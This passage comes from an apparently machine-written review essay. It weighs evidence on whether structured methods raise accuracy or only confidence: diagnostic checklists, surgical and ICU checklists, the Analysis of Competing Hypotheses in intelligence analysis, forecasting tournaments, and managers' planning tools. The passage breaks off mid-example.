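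Kämmer and colleagues found that the list raised students' confidence by about 10 points whether or not it included the correct diagnosis, after adjusting for case difficulty and the accuracy of the final diagnosis. Students seem to have found an incomplete list almost as reassuring as a complete one, much as people in the fault-tree experiments failed to allow for missing branches.

Some of the added confidence may have come from writing out the possibilities rather than from reading a list. Students who only wrote down their own ideas also reported more confidence than the control group, although that difference could be due to chance. Students whose list omitted the answer were only about 3 points more confident than those who wrote down their own ideas.

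Kämmer and colleagues also measured self-monitoring, which is how much more confident people are when they are right than when they are wrong. This gap was about 11 points in the control group, 10 when the list omitted the answer and 3 when the list included it. None of the differences between groups was significant, and with six cases per student the measure was imprecise. There was no sign that the list helped students notice their mistakes. Students with the list spent longer on each case but did not order more tests.

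The effect of such a list depends on how often it includes the right diagnosis. On these figures, it would have to do so for about 55% of patients to keep the confidence gap from growing. A list of common diseases could easily do that in a real clinic, and doctors using it might be better calibrated on average. But when a patient had a rare disease, the doctor would be more confident than before and no more likely to be right.

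A trial in Iowa tested lists of this kind on real patients. Fourteen physicians saw 100 patients in an emergency department and a walk-in clinic. After examining each patient, half of the physicians read aloud a card listing possible causes of the patient's main symptom, 22 on average. The researchers checked the diagnoses a month later by reviewing medical records and phoning patients.

Physicians with the cards made errors in 11.2% of cases on average and the others in 17.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). Those with the cards considered almost twice as many diagnoses (6.5 rather than 3.4). But reading the card led a physician to correct a wrong diagnosis for only one of 53 patients, whose swollen legs were a side effect of medication. No physician switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

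So even if the difference in error rates was real, reading the card can't explain much of it. Physicians who knew that a card was coming may have thought harder beforehand. Among emergency physicians the error rates were 19% and 45%, but only five physicians contributed to that comparison. The researchers estimated that a proper test would need 230 patients in each group. They did not ask how confident the physicians were, so nobody knows whether considering six or seven possibilities made them surer of the one they chose.

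### Checking the tracing again

A content checklist can also list features to examine instead of possible answers. Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer (2013), in *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions*, asked 15 cardiology fellows to interpret difficult ECGs and then check their own work. The fellows corrected 19.2% of their errors when they used a five-item checklist covering features such as heart rate and rhythm, compared with 1.8% when they checked without one. They all did the unaided check first, on different tracings, so the conditions were not perfectly matched.

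A second experiment, reported in *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues, 2015), varied the order and tracked where people looked. Sixteen cardiology residents checked half of their ECG readings with a list of features and half after a simple instruction to check their interpretation. With the list, they corrected more errors per tracing (0.27 instead of 0.04), spent longer (32 seconds instead of 21) and looked at more of the tracing.

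This suggests that a list of features helps by making people re-examine the evidence. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) summarises a related study in which a checklist for examining the heart raised accuracy from 46% to 51%. The checklist helped only if doctors could gather more information while they used it.

The residents had made about 1.5 errors per tracing before the check, so more than four-fifths of their errors remained after it. A doctor who works through a checklist and finds nothing wrong might reasonably feel more confident, but may gain more confidence than is justified by a check that corrects fewer than one error in five. Neither experiment measured confidence, so they can show the benefit of a checklist but not whether doctors overestimated it.

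Later results were less encouraging. *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned 61 doctors to use a process checklist, a content checklist or no checklist. Each doctor read 20 ECGs, half of them designed to mislead. Neither checklist produced a significant improvement.

*Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists* (Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues, 2026) also found no benefit from a ten-item checklist when 31 Spanish paediatricians looked for signs of dangerous heart conditions in children's ECGs. Those with the checklist correctly flagged 73% of the dangerous tracings and those without it flagged 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A reminder to measure a particular interval may not help a doctor who has rarely had to interpret one.

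### Prompts to think again

Process checklists don't need a list of diseases, so one could in principle serve every patient. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested SLOW, a prompt for doctors to consider whether they are sure, what is lacking from the data, what would follow if the opposite were true, and what the worst case would be. Doctors and medical students solved ten online cases written to trigger common biases, and half of the participants had to answer the SLOW questions after each case.

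Participants who used the prompt got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 for the control group. The prompt didn't slow people significantly either. The trial needed about 168 people but ended with 76 usable sets of answers because most participants gave up or rushed through the cases, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

O'Sullivan and Schofield also interviewed 20 other doctors and students while they worked through the cases, 15 of them with the prompt. These users liked it, and the interviews suggested that it made them more thoughtful and accurate. Critics of popular decision methods worry about this kind of contrast between interviews and trial results. However, the interviews and the trial involved different people, and nobody stated a probability of being right.

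*An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation* (McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) found a similar mismatch. Fourteen radiographers read five sets of X-rays with help from an AI system, then read them again with both the AI and a checklist. Average accuracy went from 73% to 67% and average confidence from 67% to 68%, but neither change was significant. Nine of the 14 said the checklist was more useful than the AI.

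Six radiographers became more confident, but none of them became more accurate. Three others became less accurate and also less confident, so their confidence at least changed in the appropriate direction. With five cases each and no control group, the results can't support much beyond these observations.

Guided reflection is a longer procedure. People write down the evidence for and against their first diagnosis and some alternatives, then choose. It resembles the table of reasons that reduced overconfidence in Koriat and colleagues' quiz experiment, but its results in medicine are mixed.

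Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, tested deliberate reflection on 61 Brazilian medical students diagnosing skin conditions from pictures. Students who reflected got 50% right, while students who did a word puzzle instead got 38%. Average confidence was 64% with reflection and 59% with the puzzle, and overconfidence was 15 and 20 points respectively. The differences in confidence and overconfidence were not statistically significant.

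Before anyone reflected, the reflection group's first answers were already more accurate by more than 5 points, about half of the 11-point advantage. The researchers had assigned whole classes to each condition instead of randomising individual students. Still, the reflection group improved slightly between the first and final answers while the other group got slightly worse, and the difference between those changes was significant. On difficult pictures, both groups remained overconfident by more than 30 points.

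Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, found that guided reflection did not improve accuracy among 186 students in Ireland. Students who gave only a first impression were right 47% of the time. The final diagnosis was right 42% of the time for those who reflected on two alternatives and 41% for those asked for six. Confidence did not change significantly during the reflection. Students changed their diagnosis in 70 cases, and in 40 of these they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

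The students who reflected included the right diagnosis in their written lists more than 70% of the time, but often didn't choose it. A process checklist with the question "what else can it be?" can help students think of the right diagnosis, but those who lack the knowledge to weigh the alternatives may still pick the wrong one.

### Is content better than process?

In theory, this difference favors content checklists, because they supply some of the missing knowledge. AHRQ called them more promising than process checklists but noted that the evidence was thin. In an experiment it describes, Shimizu and colleagues gave medical students a list of possible diagnoses, a general debiasing checklist or neither. Only the list of diagnoses improved accuracy on difficult cases. On easy cases, using a checklist made students less accurate.

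The advantage of content has not held up in every comparison. Sibbald and colleagues' 2019 experiment found no benefit from either kind, and the Rotterdam trainees had similar accuracy with both. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), a meta-analysis, started with 29 experiments on 2,732 people. After leaving out three in which participants had trained with the tool, it estimated that the tools improved accuracy by a small amount, 0.20 standard deviations, which means an average person using one would do better than about 58% of people without one. It found no feature that made some tools more effective than others.

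Reviews that group the studies differently reach more favorable conclusions about process methods. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, a review of 44 studies, estimated a benefit of 0.38 standard deviations from guided reflection. *Dual process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* covered 28 studies and concluded that cognitive forcing strategies, which make doctors stop and question their first idea, improved both accuracy and confidence judgments. Most of its studies involved students or junior doctors, who may have different weaknesses from experienced doctors.

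The benefit in real clinics may also be smaller than these averages. AHRQ points out that experiments often use unusually complex cases, where there is more room for improvement, and require people to use the checklist every time. In a clinic, most cases are simpler and doctors may skip the checklist. Using a checklist can also take time and lead to extra tests, which most of the experiments did not measure.

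Overall, diagnostic checklists seem to improve accuracy a little. The few experiments that also measured confidence do not generally show it rising more than accuracy. It clearly did in one situation, when students relied on a list that lacked the correct diagnosis.

### Surgery and intensive care

The best-known action checklist is the World Health Organization's 19-item list for surgery. The team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports on its introduction at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania.

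After hospitals introduced the checklist, complications fell from 11% to 7% of patients and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. But the researchers compared each hospital with its own earlier results, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed. Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* notes that outcomes improved even though teams did not complete every item, and that experts disagreed over whether to credit the checklist or the accompanying change in culture.

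Hospitals around the world soon adopted the list, and Ontario required its hospitals to use one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each one introduced its checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. Complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82% and deaths from 0.71% to 0.65%, but neither change was statistically significant. The results rule out anything like the halving of deaths in the eight-hospital study but are compatible with a reduction of up to a fifth.

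*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) reports a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals. Five surgical specialties started using the checklist one after another in random order (a stepped-wedge design). Specialties that had not yet started served as a comparison, which helps separate the checklist's effect from general improvement over time. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that drop could have been due to chance.

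Results in intensive care are similarly mixed. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* describes Peter Pronovost's programme to prevent infections from catheters in large veins, which included a checklist. In another before-and-after comparison, the infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months.

CHECKLIST-ICU (2016), a randomised trial in 118 Brazilian intensive care units, tested a daily checklist as part of a broader programme. Half of the units used the checklist on ward rounds, set goals for each patient and had someone remind clinicians to follow them up. In those units 32.9% of patients died in hospital, compared with 34.8% in the others. After adjustment for differences between the units and their patients, the odds of death were practically the same (odds ratio 1.02). Rates of bloodstream infection and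 pneumonia did not differ significantly.

| Study | Comparison | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Before and after, 8 hospitals | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11% to 7% |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after, 101 hospitals | 0.71% to 0.65% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Haugen and colleagues | Randomised order, 2 hospitals | 1.6% to 1.0% | 19.9% to 11.5% |
| CHECKLIST-ICU | Randomised units, 118 units | 34.8% without, 32.9% with | No significant difference in major infections |

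Complication rates cannot be compared between rows because the studies counted complications differently. Urbach and colleagues used administrative records, which tend to miss minor complications. Comparisons within each row are more informative, and they show that a checklist programme can be followed by a large improvement or almost none.

### Do staff notice the difference?

Several of these studies included surveys about safety, which can at least show whether beliefs and outcomes moved together. None recorded staff estimates of the probability that a patient would come to harm.

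In the eight-hospital study, staff attitudes to safety and patient outcomes improved together. Results published in 2011 showed that the average score on a survey of these attitudes rose from 3.91 to 4.01 out of 5 after the hospitals introduced the checklist. Hospitals where attitudes improved more also tended to have larger falls in complications (a correlation of 0.71). About 79% of staff thought the checklist had prevented errors, and 93% said they would want it used for their own operation. Eight hospitals are too few to establish a strong link, but the staff's good opinion of the checklist was consistent with their patients' outcomes.

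In the Brazilian trial, staff in units with the programme gave higher ratings for teamwork and patient safety, but deaths did not fall. A manager who relied on the survey would have concluded that the programme was making patients safer. The staff had some grounds for thinking so, because care improved in several ways, including lighter sedation and less catheter use. They may have judged the care correctly but overestimated how much it would change survival. The researchers compared 20 secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two of the improvements could be due to chance.

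In Norway, patients' outcomes improved substantially in the trial, but an earlier study by Haugen and colleagues at one of the two hospitals had found that the checklist had only a limited effect on staff's perceptions of safety. Perceived safety is therefore a poor substitute for outcomes, because it can rise without a fall in deaths and barely change when complications fall.

### Boxes ticked without the step being done

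Outsiders usually see only the completed checklist, which may be a poor record of what happened in the operating room. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, observed 142 operations at a children's hospital in the United States. The hospital's records showed that teams had completed the pre-incision part of the checklist every time. The observers found that teams carried out an average of four of the 13 items properly, and that no team carried out all of them properly.

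Pickering and colleagues (2013) watched 294 operations in British hospitals. Teams attempted the check before the incision in 87% of the operations. They communicated all the required information in only 55% of those checks, and the whole team was present in 77%. Teams attempted the final check, before the patient leaves the room, in 9% of operations.

A surgeon who ticks a box without doing the step presumably knows it was skipped, but a hospital director who sees 100% completion is in the same position as the plant manager with the review board's form. The completion figure could plausibly give directors false assurance, though none of these studies measured directors' confidence.

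The main defence of checklists against the Ontario results is also that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, replied that the hospitals probably had not used the checklist as fully as they reported. He doubted claims of perfect compliance, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Other defenders argue that three months is too short for operating teams to change their habits, and that a government order is a poor way to persuade them.

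The observations in operating rooms make Leape's reply believable. A reminder to give an antibiotic can't prevent an infection if nobody reads it out. The Norwegian trial also shows that the same checklist can reduce complications when hospitals introduce it with more care. Those results deserve more weight than Ontario's on the question of whether the checklist can work.

For a health ministry deciding whether to require checklists, Ontario is closer to the right test, because the ministry will get the typical level of implementation, not the best. If supporters credit every success to the checklist and blame every failure on poor implementation, no result could count against it. To avoid this, researchers would have to observe teams and record how well they carried out the steps before learning which hospitals had better outcomes.

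Weak implementation also explains some results better than others. In the eight-hospital study, complications fell by more than a third although teams often missed items, so perfect compliance can't be necessary for improvement. In Brazil, clinicians received daily reminders and changed several of their practices, but the death rate stayed about the same. This may be partly because the programme targeted steps that had too little influence on whether very sick patients survived, which completing the checklist more honestly would not have changed.

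## Do structured methods improve intelligence analysis and forecasting?

Intelligence analysts answer questions such as whether a country is building a nuclear weapon. Their evidence is often unreliable, and they may wait years to find out whether they were right. Critics partly blamed bad intelligence for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the US Congress then required analysts to use structured techniques. Other Western governments made similar reforms.

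Agencies adopted most of these techniques because they seemed sensible, and made little effort to test whether they worked. Forecasting researchers have scored thousands of people's predictions against what happened. Their experiments give more support to structured methods, and some measured both confidence and accuracy.

### A matrix of evidence

The best-known technique is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a veteran of the CIA, designed it to stop analysts from collecting evidence for a favourite explanation and neglecting the alternatives. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, describe a version with eight steps:

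1. List all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the important evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. In each cell, rate how well the two fit, from −2 (highly inconsistent) through 0 (neutral or not applicable) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero counts as the most likely.
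6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few crucial items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusion.
8. Name future events to watch for.

Step 5 can produce strange results, as in this example from Mandel and colleagues:

| Evidence | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Item 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 5 | −2 | −1 |
| Total of negative ratings | −2 | −1 |
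| Total of all ratings | 6 | 0 |

B wins, although four items strongly support A and only one weakly supports B. The analyst rated each of those four items 2 for A, then ignored the ratings.

Those ratings contain useful information. Suppose a rating of 2 means the item had an 80% chance of turning up if the hypothesis were true, and ratings of 1, 0, −1 and −2 mean 65%, 50%, 35% and 20%. If the items are independent, the evidence as a whole is almost three times as likely under A as under B. An analyst who started out thinking A and B equally likely should now think A is 74% likely, but ACH ranks B first.

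The rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. Mandel and colleagues object that intelligence hypotheses usually concern particular events, and that a single piece of evidence can rarely rule out such a hypothesis. Ignoring supporting evidence does no harm if the evidence fits every hypothesis equally well, but in the example it fits A much better than B.

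The result also depends on where each analyst draws the line between −1 and −2. Suppose two analysts agree that five items count mildly against A and three count more strongly against B. Both give A a total of −5. One uses −2 freely, so she gives B −6 and prefers A. The other saves −2 for extreme cases, so he gives B −3 and prefers B.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. They randomly assigned half to take the ACH course run by the analysts' organisation before the test and to use ACH on the test. The other half took the course afterwards and could approach the test however they liked.

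The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts also knew how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe, and which of them the man had. The researchers treated the characteristics as independent and calculated that the right probabilities were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

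Analysts' estimates differed from these figures by an average of 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), and with 25 people in each group, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest effect in either direction. Both groups did better than random answers, which would have been off by 33 points, but much worse than an analyst who ignored everything about the man and repeated the tribes' population shares, who would have been off by only 9.5.

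ACH did help analysts judge how useful each characteristic was for identifying the man's tribe. The average correlation between their ratings and a mathematical measure of usefulness was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without it. Among the untrained analysts, those who judged usefulness better also gave more accurate probabilities. This link was almost absent in the ACH group, perhaps because those analysts judged each piece of evidence well but then combined the evidence with a crude sum.

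The researchers did not ask the analysts how confident they were, but the probabilities give a hint. The man could belong to only one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. On average, they added up to 154% without ACH and 177% with it, though this difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.13). The excess was spread over rival hypotheses, which is not the same as being too sure of one answer. When the question was only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the totals in both groups were close to 100%. The experiment could not measure calibration because everyone judged the same man.

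### How analysts used the method

The analysts' written work shows that few of them followed ACH exactly. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), only 5 of the 25 trained analysts relied on the negative ratings alone, while 19 combined supporting and opposing evidence. Only 3 of the trained analysts took the tribes' population shares into account, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained analysts. ACH has no step for using such background rates. In the ACH group, 36% made the right tribe their first choice, compared with 33% of the others.

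Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix. Dhami and colleagues could check the reasoning of 16 untrained analysts, all of whom reached the conclusion their working implied. A policymaker given one of the nine mismatched matrices could easily misunderstand how the analyst reached the conclusion, much as a hospital director can misread a fully ticked surgical checklist. The study did not measure the confidence of analysts or readers.

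Most of these analysts abandoned the step with the weakest justification, even though they had just finished the course and had the steps in front of them. A British defence handbook also abandons that step, telling analysts to score how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true and then add up the scores. Supporters of ACH could reply that it can't work if people don't follow it, but, as with Ontario's surgical checklists, typical use is what matters to an agency deciding whether to pay for the course.

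### Less tidy evidence

Real intelligence rarely comes with exact percentages. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an experiment that used vaguer evidence, with 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. In six cases, participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist, based on a background check with a verdict such as "likely" and reports from two informants of varying reliability. Half of the participants used ACH.

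These cases had no right answers, so the researchers tested whether people's judgments were consistent. Participants had said beforehand what probability they attached to terms such as "likely", so the researchers could work out what each person should conclude from the evidence. ACH did not bring people's answers closer to those conclusions. Some cases were mirror images of others, and people's probabilities for matching cases differed by 22 points with ACH and 18 without it. The effect of ACH on this gap was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

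People using ACH also gave weight to worthless evidence. A report from an informant they thought was as likely to be wrong as right should not have changed their ratings, but on average it had about a third of the effect of a report from a perfectly reliable informant.

The experiment did not measure confidence separately or compare it with accuracy. However, both groups gave probabilities that were too cautious. After the researchers rescaled each pair to add up to 100%, the probabilities were 13 points from 50% on average, while participants' own readings of the evidence implied 33 points. If ACH made people much too sure of themselves, its users would probably have been less cautious than the others, but they were not.

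Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which people judged probabilities before and after using ACH. The group's averaged judgments were less accurate afterwards. Participants tended to treat two pieces of evidence that always occurred together as independent. Counting the same fact twice could make a person overconfident, but the summary includes no confidence results.

Another experiment tested only the layout of the matrix, with 161 staff and students at a British university. One hypothesis was stronger on the supporting evidence alone, and the other was stronger when the opposing evidence was counted too. A slight majority of those who saw the hypotheses in columns, as in ACH, chose the first, while most of those who saw them in rows chose the second. So the standard layout may not be the best one for preventing the bias that ACH is meant to reduce.

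The same researchers then gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets with no training in ACH, and 66% of them weighed both supporting and opposing evidence. Only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, so the bias may be less common among analysts than Heuer feared. In both studies, the researchers checked whether participants' probabilities added up, but did not compare confidence with accuracy.

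These experiments are fairly good evidence that ACH does not improve accuracy much, if at all, but they do not show that it makes analysts more confident. An official US guide calls ACH "a highly effective technique" without citing evidence, but trust in a method is not the same as confidence in a particular judgment. ACH also makes people consider evidence against each hypothesis, and in quiz experiments a similar step, listing opposing reasons, reduced overconfidence.

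More confidence might even improve analysts' forecasts. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2014 study of real strategic forecasts, which found that intelligence analysts were underconfident and that making their forecasts more extreme removed much of this bias.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

Agencies can also correct analysts' answers afterwards, without changing the analysts' method. Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%. Subtracting 5 percentage points from each gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%, the closest set of numbers that adds up to 100%.

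In the tribes experiment, this kind of correction reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. The correction helped the ACH group more, because their totals were further from 100%, and it left the groups almost equally accurate. Averaging the answers of three analysts gave most of the benefit of averaging all 50.

Much of the improvement came from pulling extreme answers towards the middle. When the researchers averaged random numbers instead, the error fell by a similar amount. Random answers average out at 25% for each tribe, and someone who gave that answer every time would have been off by only 13.5 points. But averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the tribes more accurate, which it could not do for random numbers, so the analysts' answers contained some knowledge.

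These corrections change the probability that the reader receives and need not affect how sure any analyst feels. They also require few resources, and an agency can test them on old forecasts before relying on them. Mandel and colleagues also describe a classified prediction market where US intelligence analysts could see the group's combined forecast. Its forecasts were substantially more accurate than those the agencies produced on the same questions in the usual way.

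### An hour of training

The largest forecasting experiments come from tournaments that the US intelligence agencies' research arm began in 2011. Five university teams recruited volunteers to predict world events, such as whether Russia would test a certain kind of missile by a given date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some of its forecasters to a training course that took less than an hour.

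*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that forecasters who took a training course had better Brier scores than untrained forecasters in all four years of a tournament, by between 6% and 12%. The course taught them to start by asking how often similar events had happened before, and covered historical trends, averaging several opinions, simple statistical models and common biases. In the first year, some forecasters instead took a course on questioning assumptions and imagining best and worst cases, modelled on the training that intelligence agencies already used. They improved as much as the other trained forecasters, so agency-style techniques don't always fail.

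Part of the benefit of training may have come from extra effort. In the first year, trained people updated their forecasts more often, which accounted for some of their advantage. Forecasts that people explained with comparison classes were especially accurate, but people chose when to use these classes, so the classes may not have caused the difference. The analysis included only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so the results could be misleading if training affected who attempted that many.

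A companion study measured confidence and accuracy together. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed almost 500,000 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years. For each forecast, they took the outcome that the person thought most likely, and treated its probability as the person's confidence. Forecasters worked either alone or in online teams of about 15:

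| Group | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Among people working alone, training reduced confidence by 1.4 points and raised accuracy by 0.8, which roughly halved their overconfidence. If structure mainly made people more confident, we would expect the opposite. The changes were small but lasted for months after a single hour of training, and the training probably caused them because people were assigned to it at random.

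Among untrained forecasters, teamwork raised confidence by 0.9 points and accuracy by 2.2, so the added confidence was justified. Its effect on overconfidence alone was not statistically significant. In Heath and Gonzalez's experiments, discussing sports predictions had raised confidence without improving accuracy. But the tournament teams had more time to gather information, and the organisers encouraged them to challenge one another's arguments. Team members never met in person and did not have to agree on a forecast.

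Even good forecasters were overconfident when they claimed certainty. Moore and colleagues found that when people said they were 100% sure, they were right only 84% of the time, less often than when they said 95%. This overconfidence appeared in every group, trained or not, and claims of certainty were least accurate when made long before a question closed. A average gap of one or two points between confidence and accuracy can therefore hide large errors in the forecasts that people would be most inclined to act on.

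The course was not quite a structured procedure, because nobody had to work through its steps before each forecast. The tournament website was closer to one, because it made everyone give a probability to every possible outcome and required the probabilities to add up to 100%. That requirement prevented the kind of error British analysts made with the four tribes.

Forecasters also learned their scores soon after questions closed and could see how they ranked against others. This may be one reason they were so well calibrated. Political experts in an earlier study, who had neither training nor prompt feedback, were persistently overconfident, but the people and questions in the two studies were different. Everyone in the tournament received scores, so the experiment cannot show how much scoring helped. Calibration improved during each tournament year, but people with two or three years' experience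 were no better calibrated than people with one.

### Combining forecasts

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues attribute the Good Judgment Project's win to finding talented people, training them, putting them in teams, placing the best of them in elite teams, and combining everyone's forecasts with new algorithms. Two of these five steps involve picking better forecasters, so the project's success is not entirely evidence for better procedures. In the project's first two years, Mellers et al. found that training, teamwork and the elite teams each improved both calibration and resolution.

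*Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's forecasts beat a simple average of the crowd. Its algorithms gave less weight to old forecasts and made the combined forecast more extreme than the average. Making the forecast more extreme makes sense when people have different information. If ten forecasters each say 70% for different reasons, someone who knew all ten reasons would be surer than any of them. One common formula squares the odds, which turns 70% into about 84%.

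So an algorithm that deliberately raises confidence can improve forecasts. It would make them worse if the forecasters had all read the same article, because their agreement would then add little information. The right adjustment depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, and researchers can estimate that adjustment only by comparing many past forecasts with what happened.

### Setting a range before giving an estimate

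Some procedures for consulting experts make them give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best estimate, which might stop them from fixing on one number. Mandel, Collins and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 550 people (*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, 2020). Participants estimated percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. They all gave a range, their confidence that it contained the true value, and a best estimate, but half gave the best estimate first and half gave it last.

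Best estimates were slightly more accurate in all nine comparisons when participants gave them last, and the average error fell from about 22 points to 20. The difference was not significant in eight of the comparisons, so the researchers doubted that the procedure was worth the extra time. Pooling the experiments gave a small benefit of 0.285 standard deviations, so these results don't show that the order has no effect.

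Average confidence was between 73% and 76% in every group. The order did not change it significantly, and it did not improve calibration. After the researchers adjusted the ranges to represent 80% confidence, the ranges contained the truth only about 65% of the time. If anything, starting with a range made people slightly more accurate and no more confident, but it left them just as overconfident about their ranges. Everyone gave a range, so the experiments cannot show whether giving one helps.

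### Forecasts of AI progress

Tournament methods have done less well on AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and the general public made some of the largest errors. AI experts came closer but still expected too little progress, while AI company leaders expected slightly too much.

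For example, superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion in July. Todd made a large error too. He predicted that AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

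The superforecasters' record shows that careful forecasting methods don't guarantee accuracy in a new field. Comparison classes, which seemed useful in the tournaments, may mislead when progress is much faster than anything in the past. But nobody had similar people forecast the same AI questions without these methods, so the record can't show how the methods affected accuracy. Comparing the superforecasters with the public can't isolate that effect either, because the two groups differed in too many other ways.

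The errors also don't show how overconfident the forecasters were. Someone who predicts $90 billion but thinks $150 billion is quite possible is less overconfident than someone who makes the same prediction and rules out $150 billion. Many of the questions also depend on the overall pace of AI progress. A forecaster who misjudged that pace would be wrong about both revenue and mathematics, so a long list of misses may come from a single mistake.

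## Do planning tools and scoring rubrics improve managers' decisions as much as managers believe?

The tournament forecasters learned their scores soon after each question closed. Managers rarely get comparable feedback. They see a year's costs, but not what the costs would have been without their planning software.

Researchers can measure whether a tool improves decisions by giving people a simulated business, or a choice with a known right answer, and comparing results with and without the tool. In some of these experiments, people overrated planning tools that had helped them little, and in others they didn't notice that a tool had helped. In hiring, managers tend to trust an informal conversation more than a scored interview, although the scored interview predicts job performance better.

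### Planning production with a what-if tool

A what-if tool forecasts the results of a plan before a manager commits to it. The user enters a production level, reads the forecast cost, then changes the level and tries again. Davis and Kottemann (1994) tested how such a tool affects production planning and how its users think it does in *User Perceptions of Decision Support Effectiveness*.

In their first experiment, 45 managers planned production with the tool and without it. Thirty-nine thought the tool had helped, but only 26 did better with it, so at least 13 saw a benefit that their own results did not show. Even the 26 is close to the 22 or 23 expected by luck if the tool made no difference. Average costs were $2.7 million in one condition and $2.9 million in the other, which was not a statistically significant difference.

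Costs can contradict a manager's belief that a tool improved planning, but not her report that she was satisfied. The belief is not a stated probability that a particular plan is good, however, and a manager whose costs rose could still reasonably think that the tool had helped and that she had been unlucky.

Seeing their results barely changed the managers' beliefs. This is understandable, because each manager's own results were weak evidence. The lack of a clear benefit appears only when all 45 sets of results are combined.

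The second experiment compared people's plans with a simple planning rule. Following the rule would have cost $0.47 million, while their plans cost $6.6 million, about 14 times as much. Participants who received no feedback on the rule still saw no difference between the two approaches.

Even a difference that large is easy to miss, because $6.6 million looks bad only beside the other figure. Most organisations use one planning method at a time, so they have no second figure for comparison. They could get one with little effort by working out what a simple rule would have decided in last year's cases.

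### Choosing a student with the Analytic Hierarchy Process

The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) breaks a choice into many small comparisons. Someone choosing among university applicants first compares the criteria in pairs, saying how much more important one is than the other. They then compare the applicants in pairs on each criterion. Software turns the answers into weights and scores and recommends the applicant with the highest total.

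Suppose a user thinks that school grades matter three times as much as test scores. Grades get a weight of 0.75 and test scores 0.25. If Ana is twice as strong as Ben on grades, she gets two-thirds of the points for grades and he gets one-third. If Ben is three times as strong on tests, he gets three-quarters of those points. The totals are:

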